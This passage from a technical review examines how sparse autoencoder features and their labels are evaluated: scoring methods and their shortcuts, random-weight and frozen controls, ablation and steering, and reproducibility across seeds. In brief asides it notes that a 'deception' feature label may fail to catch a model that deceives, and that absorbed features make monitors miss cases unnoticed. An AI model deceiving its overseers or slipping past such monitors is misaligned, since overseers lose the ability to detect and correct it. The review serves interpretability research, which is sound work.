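| Always answers "no" | 0 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Misses most firing passages | 1 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Raises some false alarms | 4 of 4 | 7 of 10 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Makes one mistake | 3 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

An average score of 0.8 means 11.2 correct answers out of 14, only 1.2 more than a judge would get by always answering "no". With these labels, the judge might find less than a third of the firing passages and raise no false alarms, or it might find all of them and raise some. Both cases can give the same score, so it is better to report separately the share of firing passages the judge finds and the share of other passages it wrongly marks as firing.

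A judge can also easily reject random passages using a label that is too broad. For example, if a feature fires only on French poetry, a judge using the label "poetry" will still reject nearly every random web page. Delisle and Tan added a harder test with passages on which the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar direction does. They also used separate articles for writing and testing labels, and had two models from different companies test each other's labels.

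In fuzzing, the number of marked tokens can reveal the correct answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages where the feature fires and 3.6 in the others. Within each run, every passage where the feature does not fire was supposed to get the same number of marks. A rule that answered "yes" whenever a passage's count differed from this number had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the label or the text, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read both. A simpler rule that used only the marks in a run reached 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models, but the results for a small set of Gemma runs were inconclusive.

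This does not show that the language models relied on the marks. Removing the cue left one scorer's average unchanged, and Chen did not find that published rankings of features are wrong. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label if someone could score higher without reading it. Chen recommends reporting the best score that any label-free rule achieves on the same passages, and checking that the scorer does no better than that rule when the labels are shuffled. The SAEBench test uses passages without marks, so it avoids this flaw. The SAE needs controls too, because SAEs trained on language models with random weights can score close to ordinary ones.

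### Better reconstruction does not guarantee better features

SAEBench has seven measures besides the label score. Karvonen and colleagues used them to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven types, mostly on Gemma-2-2B. They found that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably improve the other measures. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best reconstructions and Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven types, but Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at typical L0 values.

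One of those five tests starts with a classifier for people's professions that has learned to rely on gender. The researchers set a few gender-related features to zero and measure how much better the classifier identifies professions. This works well only if a small group of features contains most of the information about gender and little else, which reconstruction error does not measure.

ReLU SAEs, the oldest type, reconstructed activations worst, but large ones with an L0 above 200 were the best at classifying text with a single feature. No L0 was best for everything, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, classification peaked at a higher L0 of about 200.

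As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, label scores and reconstruction generally improved, but absorption worsened in every type of SAE tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

### Labels that are too broad and features that stay silent

When a feature fails to fire on text that fits its label, the problem may be with the label or the feature. If the label is "contractions with n't" and the feature fires only on "can't", the label is too broad, and a narrower one fixes the problem. But if absorption causes a feature for words that begin with S to miss an arbitrary 5% of them, no short label can describe which words it misses. Anyone who uses such a feature for monitoring will miss cases without knowing it.

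Ordinary label tests rarely reveal this second problem, because they take their positive examples from passages on which the feature fired. A passage on which the feature should have fired but didn't enters the test only if it happens to be picked as one of the non-firing examples.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured a feature's sensitivity without using its label, so that a bad label could not affect the result. They gave 15 short passages on which the feature fires to GPT-4.1 mini and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. In early trials, adding automatically generated labels to the prompt lowered that share, apparently because some labels were too general.

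In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 on the SAEBench label test, which allows at most one mistake in 14. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. To check that the new passages were fair tests, people compared them with the originals without knowing the source of each. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

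Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The true figures may be lower, because the method leaves out rare features and those that need a longer context. It left out 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features stay active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and increased both the dictionary size and the number of features allowed per token. The sensitivity of rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features stayed above 0.95.

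They then varied dictionary size and the number of features per token separately. Dictionary size made little difference, but the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 with 32 features per token to 0.591 with 64 and 0.497 with 128. Many rare features only just make the TopK cutoff, and a small change in wording can push them below it. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% fell below it after rewording, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. Adding a training term that keeps these features ranked above their closest competitors raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points.

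Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as dictionary size increased and rose as L0 increased, while Huang and colleagues found that size had almost no effect and that sensitivity fell as L0 increased. Differences in their methods could explain the disagreement. Tian and colleagues used new passages with the same pattern, averaged over all the features that passed their filters, and worked with much larger dictionaries. Huang and colleagues looked at a fixed range of frequencies and used paraphrases, which can remove the wording that a feature responds to. Neither study settles which L0 is best for sensitivity. For a single important feature, it is easy to write a few dozen new passages and count how many make it fire.

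### Why averages need weighting

Papers often summarize a dictionary by averaging the label scores of randomly chosen features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that this can be misleading, because a reader of the model's activations encounters some features far more often than others. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each feature fires. If feature *i* has label score sᵢ and fires on a share pᵢ of tokens, the weighted average is

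(p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₘsₘ) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)

The denominator, the sum of the firing rates, equals L0.

Suppose a dictionary has 9,900 features that each fire on 0.01% of tokens and have labels that score 0.95, and 100 features that each fire on half of all tokens and have labels that score 0.5. The plain average score is 0.95. But a typical token has about one active feature from the first group and 50 from the second, so the average weighted by how often each feature fires is 0.51. Almost every feature active on that token would have a useless label.

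In real SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, Smith and colleagues found that features that fire often tend to have lower scores. Plain averages showed no clear pattern across SAEs, but weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly every type of SAE. They also tried adding a penalty for features that fire very often. This removed most of these features and generally improved the weighted scores, but made reconstruction slightly worse. They warned that the penalty may just split one unreadable feature into several rarer ones, and that some frequent features may have a meaning nobody has found yet.

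The weighted average is useful for someone who reads whole feature lists. It is less useful in a search for rare problems, because the relevant features may fire so seldom that they barely affect the average. In that case, only the scores of those features matter.

### How much scores depend on the setup

Even the score of a single feature is unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature gets the same score each time, and values near zero mean scores from one run barely predict scores from the next. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor. The table gives their results for Apertus-8B, an open model.

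| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random choice of passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Model that writes the labels | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the labels | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable scoring method overall. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, and its scores changed even when a label was reworded without changing its meaning. This is a reason to trust fuzzing less, even though its scores agreed well with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' tests.

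The type of SAE mattered much less than the procedure. On a smaller model, Pythia-160M, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. Two papers can therefore report different label scores for two types of SAE because they used different passages.

Averages over many features were steadier, with mean detection scores on Pythia-160M ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. But the ten highest-scoring features in one random draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses label scores to pick features for closer study.

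Some of the instability may be less alarming than it looks, because a feature can really be easier to describe on web text than on computer code, and because the intraclass correlation is low whenever most features have similar scores, even if the noise is small. Each comparison also covered at most 267 features, with a single scorer and one layer per model. Still, changing the random draw reordered the features, which should not happen. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws and distrusting the scores if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the overlap between top features is less than twice what chance would give. Testing a label on the kind of text where it will be used also helps, since a label such as "deception" can score well on web pages and still be useless for catching a model that deceives.

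### Finding the odd one out

Some of these problems disappear if nobody writes a label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed people five passages, four on which a feature fires and one intruder on which it does not. If people find the intruder more often than the 20% expected from guessing, they must have recognized some pattern in the other four.

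The two authors did the test themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a very small model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four passages came from the feature's highest values. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the authors' results. That is higher than any label score's agreement with people in Paulo and colleagues' study, although people there did a different task from the models.

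The test can also show whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. In one version, the feature fires on all five passages, four with activations in its highest tenth and one in its lowest tenth. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak passage 51% of the time. If features only marked a concept as present or absent, the model should be right about 20% of the time, so weak and strong activations often look different.

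Intruder detection is a good way to decide whether a feature is worth labelling. It cannot show that a particular label is right and, like the label tests, it cannot detect passages where the feature should have fired but didn't.

### Labels that come from experiments

The standard procedure produces a label in one step from existing passages. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead has GPT-5 test labels by experiment. GPT-5 reads ten passages on which the feature fires strongly and proposes four possible labels. For each label, it writes a new text that should make the feature fire, runs the text through the model under study and checks the feature's value. It then accepts, rejects or refines the label, or tries another text. If several labels remain, the final description can include more than one meaning.

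The researchers discovered the "can't" feature this way, in a transcoder (a close relative of an SAE) for Qwen3-4B. Neuronpedia's label described English contractions with "n't", but the feature did not fire on "won't" or "don't". In another case, a Gemma feature fired on code locks, which stop parts of a program from interfering with each other, in Python, C++ and Java, but not on "He turned the lock on the door." Passages where a feature fires cannot reveal such limits, because they include no text on which it fails to fire.

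Han and colleagues measured how reliably text written from a label makes the feature fire. At layer 23 of gpt-oss-20b, this rose from 0.12 with Neuronpedia's method to 0.67 with SAGE, and at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B it rose from 0.75 to 0.97. Predictions of firing on existing text improved less, and in one case not at all. They tested only ten features per layer, so the individual figures are rough. SAGE also calls a large model repeatedly, so it is better suited to a few important features than to a whole dictionary.

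In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write better labels. They inserted a feature's direction into the model's activations and asked the model what the direction represents. Another model wrote texts from each of several candidate labels, and the researchers picked the label whose texts activated the feature most strongly. They then trained the first model to write labels like that one more often and plausible labels that failed the test less often.

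On two layers of Gemma-2-9B, text written from Neuronpedia's default labels made the feature fire 21.0% and 27.8% of the time. The figures were 40.0% and 49.4% with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 46.1% and 54.5% with labels from SAEExplainer. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a stronger labelling model. Even with the best labels, the feature often did not fire on the text. This measure does not distinguish failures caused by bad labels from those caused by features with low sensitivity.

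The training method may also favor labels that name one strong trigger over labels that describe everything a feature responds to, because only the highest activation counts. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was about web development and programming instructions, and a text written from it did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label named the Dart programming language, one of its libraries, a particular file and several technical terms. A text that combined most of these produced an activation of 135.5, far above the previous maximum of 80.6. The new label is closer to what the feature responds to, but the text combined too many terms to show which of them activated it.

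## Testing features against random controls and by intervention

A feature can have an accurate label and still reveal nothing about the model. If a feature fires on every "the", its label will score perfectly, but anyone could find that pattern in the text without running the model. Text contains many such patterns, and an SAE that detects them gets good label scores even if it misses everything the model learned.

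Researchers test features in two ways. They replace part of the system with random numbers and repeat a test to see how much of the score remains. They also change a feature's value while the model runs to see whether the output changes as they would expect from the feature's label.

### SAEs trained on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers, in most versions keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. They trained SAEs on the activations and had Llama 3.1 70B write and test labels for the features. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the random and trained versions overlapped.

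A network with random weights still gives each token its own vector, so different tokens lead to different activations. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for a single token, and a label such as "the word 'bridge'" is easy to write and test. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a fresh random vector at every position, so that a token no longer had a consistent vector. Label scores then fell almost to chance.

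Features in random models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens at every layer, while features in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The average label score did not reflect this difference.

Some earlier results conflict with this. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and a 2024 study of chess models found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models, which fits the one-layer result. They argue that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept need not be rare. They claim only that average label scores cannot show whether SAEs learn anything from trained models. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues interpret the result the same way in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability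 in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies.

A label that describes a single token is weak evidence that the model has learned anything. A feature that responds to the same token differently in different contexts is better evidence, because a feature that only recognized tokens could not do this. Templeton and colleagues describe a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that fires on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Another feature fires on the function name "bar" if earlier code defines "bar" to add two numbers, but not if it multiplies them. It fires even when "bar" only calls another function that does the adding.

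### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a weighted sum of about 20 feature directions out of 3,200. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so their settings matched the data. For each true direction, the researchers found the SAE feature with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

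When all the true features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a match above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was solvable.

The researchers then made the frequencies more realistic, ranging from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is partly because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE can lower its loss a great deal by learning those and filling in the rest with blends.

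It is uncertain how far this carries over to real models, because the planted features fired independently, whereas real concepts occur together and form hierarchies. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test with both properties. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on it with an L0 of 20, TopK's average best match was 0.64 and the others' were 0.31 to 0.44. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of five types with the benchmark's recommended settings, and they reached 0.56 to 0.79 on a similar measure. The training settings may therefore matter as much as the type of SAE.

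### Freezing parts of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs in which they had fixed one part at random values. The three designs restrict the encoder and the decoder separately:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns. It shows how well an SAE can do without learned directions.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, while the thresholds and the decoder learn. It shows how well an SAE can do when chance largely decides which inputs make a feature fire.
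- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one move, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or more. The encoder learns freely. This design shows whether small adjustments to random directions are enough.

The researchers included the soft-frozen design because, in ordinary training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the training steps, when most of its directions had barely moved. By the end of training, it explained 86%.

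They used three tests besides reconstruction, including a label test and a probing test. In the label test, GPT-4o mini uses a feature's label to detect which of 100 passages make the feature fire, and half of them do. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it. Guessing scores 0.5 on both.

The editing test, called RAVEL, uses facts such as "Paris is in France". It copies some feature values from the token "Tokyo" into the activation for "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The score averages how well edits change the target fact and how well they leave other facts unchanged.

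In the paper's headline comparison, the frozen and trained SAEs scored 0.87 and 0.90 for labels, 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing. The frozen scores come from more than one design. The table gives the separate results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
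| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result most undermines the usual tests, because with tens of thousands of random features to choose from, one will usually correlate with any given concept. A good probing score therefore does not show that the SAE learned a feature for that concept.

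The editing result is less clear. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails to change the target fact but preserves all the others. One frozen SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The frozen decoder in the table scored 0.05 above the 0.5 baseline, and the trained SAE scored 0.22 above it. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53, so the near-ties there mean little.

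Only the soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one at editing, and it is much less random than its name suggests. At the limit of 0.8, a direction of length 1 has a component of 0.8 along its starting point and a component of 0.6 that training can point anywhere at right angles to it. A soft-frozen feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a concept's direction, about 30 times the 0.02 typical of a random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a feature has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary concept exactly, but their calculation does not rule out a useful partial match.

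They also tried stricter limits. At a limit of 0.95, the free component shrinks to 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Rough directions are evidently enough for these tests, which supports the paper's narrower claim that good scores do not prove the directions are accurate.

The label scores need a similar qualification, because a label describes when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88, but its encoder was fully trained. Freezing the encoder makes firing random, and only about 30% of the features in that design scored above 0.7.

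In 30 comparisons, trained SAEs were also significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three runs, so the remaining cases don't show that the versions are equal. Some tests are also too noisy to separate close scores. Chanin found that the scores from two single runs of the one-feature probing test must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different, which is more than the headline gap of 0.03.

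On some tasks, random features perform clearly worse than trained SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) describes a method that uses SAE features to find matching items in areas such as formal mathematics and biomedicine. Replacing the encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity made the results significantly worse in 16 of 17 comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues describe their own findings as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

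### Switching features off and forcing them on

An intervention tests what happens when a feature's value changes. To ablate feature *i*, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the activation x and lets the later layers run on the result:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

To steer with the feature, the researcher forces it to a chosen value *v*:

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Both formulas leave the rest of x unchanged, including the reconstruction error, which is the part of x the SAE failed to reconstruct. Some experiments instead replace x with an edited reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this also removes the reconstruction error, so the measured effect includes both the effect of the edit and the damage from a poor reconstruction.

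Templeton and colleagues used steering to test the code-error feature. When they forced it to three times its highest observed value on correct code, Claude 3 Sonnet produced an error message. When they forced it to minus five times that value on code with a bug, the model gave the output the corrected code would have produced. Forcing the addition feature on made the model output 3 for code that multiplies 1 by 2, with the explanation that the function returns a sum. The labels came from text on which the features fire, but they also correctly predicted effects in contexts where the features are normally silent.

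Ablation and steering can give different results for the same feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) showed this in a toy model that packed 22 concepts into eight dimensions, where some pairs of concepts had opposite directions. An SAE feature along the line shared by such a pair fires for only one of the two concepts, but a comparison that ignores the sign counts it as a match for both. When the second concept is present, the feature's value is already zero, so ablating it does nothing and it can't be used to monitor that concept. Steering along the same line with the right sign still controls the second concept.

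In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched features never fired when their concept was present, compared with 17 in a poor one. In a small check on GPT-2, one of seven features failed in the same way.

### Why activity does not predict effect

Changing a feature that is strongly associated with a behavior may not affect that behavior. Suppose two features always have the same value in ordinary text, and the model's answer depends only on the first. Both correlate equally with the answer, but only ablating the first changes it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) generalize this example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They prove that if an edit moves an activation in a way that differences between the observed activations cannot reproduce, then observed activations and outputs alone generally do not determine the size or sign of the edit's effect.

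In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top feature in a statistical ranking barely changed this probability, but ablating the 23rd feature raised it to 0.403.

Someone who can run the model can estimate the effect of an edit with little compute. The gradient of the output shows approximately how much the output changes for a small change in each entry of the activation. Multiplying each entry of the edit by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the products estimates the edit's effect. One backward pass per prompt provides the gradient for every feature.

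Across four combinations of model and SAE, Guo and colleagues found that this gradient estimate had the right sign for 91–97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe on the feature's activity were right for only 17–35%, which is worse than random guessing. This may be partly because the probe used only the last token and so predicted no change for features that fire only earlier. The gradient is an approximation, so it is best used to choose which features to ablate.

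### What a successful edit proves

If an edit changes the output as predicted, it shows only that adding or removing that direction has that effect at that strength and on those prompts, not that the model normally uses the feature this way. The Claude experiments used values far outside the normal range, and a ReLU feature never takes a negative value on its own.

An edit can change a model's answer through a pathway that the model never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample of this kind by Makelov and colleagues. To illustrate it, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. The second controls the answer but is always 0 unless someone edits the activation. A researcher takes a prompt without the concept, whose activation is (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the direction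 (1, 1) with the component from a prompt with the concept, whose activation is (1, 0). This adds (1, 1) to the original activation and gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the answer changes, even though the model never uses the concept to produce its answer.

If ablating a feature leaves the answer unchanged, that is not conclusive either, because the model may reach the same answer by another route when the feature is missing.

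Any large enough change to an activation can disturb the output, so an experiment needs to compare the edit with others of the same size and measure behavior that should stay the same. This is hard to score. One SAEBench test tries to do so across whole dictionaries by removing gender features from a profession classifier. On artificial data, Chanin found that a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features removed, scores on Gemma-2-2B fell as training went on. Chanin recommends dropping the test, which would remove one of the results that favor Matryoshka SAEs.

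Successful steering also does not show that the SAE was needed. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers in. Steering with the difference between average raw activations scored 84.5, and the SAE version scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers.

### Controls for a claim about a feature

1. Test the label on new text. Include near misses, especially the same tokens in a context where the label should not apply.
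2. Repeat the search with a random dictionary of the same size and L0, choosing the best feature in the same way. For a claim about a new type of SAE, train all three frozen versions on the same data and compare them on each measure separately. Each took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one GPU.
3. Write down the predicted effect, then ablate the feature on prompts where it fires. Keep the reconstruction error in place.
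4. Force the feature on where it is silent, starting with values that occur in ordinary text. If only extreme values work, report that.
5. Make edits of the same size with random directions and with unrelated features. An edit of size zero should change nothing, which checks the code.
6. Measure several behaviors that the label does not mention, on the same prompts.
7. Repeat the edits on a different kind of text. A feature that links gender and profession may work differently where the usual correlation is absent, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns.
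8. Match the claim to the evidence. The first control supports a claim about when the feature fires, and the edits support a claim about what changing it does. A claim that the model itself relies on the feature also needs tests of the later steps through which it is supposed to act.

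## Checking whether the same features come back and are the model's own

A feature can pass all of these tests and still be missing from a second SAE trained on the same activations. Such a feature may reflect the first SAE's training run more than the model.

### The seed test

The basic check is to train two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and compare their features. Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 30,001 in the other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the two SAEs' features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as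 shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the same MLP of Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The share of features with a match rose slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

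Many unmatched features were easy to label. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on detection. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. Shared features had better labels on average, but a good label is weak evidence that another run would find the same feature.

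Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed. So finding a similar feature in several of those SAEs is weaker evidence than it looks.

Results depend, sometimes heavily, on how strictly a study defines a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average similarity of each feature to its closest counterpart, the share of features whose closest counterpart is above 0.7, and the share that meets Paulo and Belrose's stricter definition. When Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens, almost no features had a close counterpart, yet pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of features. In a ReLU SAE, one pair with middling similarity matched a feature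 for medical topics such as cancer with one for mathematical expressions and code.

ReLU SAEs need less training text to become reproducible. Their strict share rose from 28% with 5 million tokens to 47% with 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on more and more data converge on the same features, but their proof assumes that only one set of features is optimal. If two dictionaries fit the activations equally well, more text won't determine which one an SAE learns.

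### Which features fail to return

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. By this looser test, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

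Unstable features fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they responded more to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. To compensate for the lower firing rate, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, but this still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing the stable features did.

Some instability arises because different runs can describe the same region of activation space with different directions. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three dimensions, but the highest similarity between directions from different sets is 0.67, so the test finds no matches. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region,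 which had fewer effective dimensions than the region occupied by stable features. In artificial data, 20 planted features confined to two dimensions reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while 80 unconfined features nearly always reappeared. The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied is another cause of instability.

As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%, so longer training did not solve the problem. The choice of sparsity rule made more difference, as these results for GPT-2 show.

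| Type of SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible but reconstruct activations less well. TopK SAEs become less stable when more features are allowed per token, which is a drawback of the higher L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend. Matryoshka SAEs are the best at avoiding absorption but are less consistent between seeds. On one measure of this consistency, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports 0.71 for Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.84 for TopK and 0.90 for ReLU.

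A team that can train an SAE several times can pool the features from each run, keep the ones that recur most often, and briefly train a new SAE that starts from them. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the resulting dictionary was much more stable and explained nearly as much variance as usual.

The seed test also helps distinguish a trained model from one with random weights, which label scores can fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, labels could still score well, but the share of features that recurred across seeds fell sharply.

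### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its features. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that track the first letter of a token. One Gemma Scope dictionary had separate features for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" rather than a single feature for the letter.

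Splitting like this does little harm, because someone interested in the letter can use both features. Chanin and colleagues detected it by training a probe on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split when adding a feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps that are hard to notice. Another Gemma Scope dictionary had a feature that fired on most tokens beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short". A feature for that word fired instead, and its direction included a small component for the letter S. That component was about a fifth as large as in the main S feature, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter.

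The model relied on the S component of the "short" feature's direction. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short", ablating this feature affected the answer far more than ablating any other. After they removed the S component from the feature's direction, ablating the feature had no significant effect. The reconstruction therefore contained the information about the letter.

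As with commas and punctuation, the sparsity penalty is lower for one combined feature than for two separate ones. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one fired only in the presence of another. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on a real language model, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed information or where the main feature fires weakly.

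Because absorption lowers the training loss, SAEs trained with different seeds may well learn features with the same gaps, so a feature can pass the seed test and still miss cases of its concept. A better check is to train a probe for the concept on the raw activations and look at the examples that the probe detects but the feature misses. No SAE feature in the study matched the probes at identifying first letters.

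### Is any dictionary the right one?

If SAEs found a model's true components, a large enough dictionary should give a definite list of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be broken down further). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly on GPT-2.

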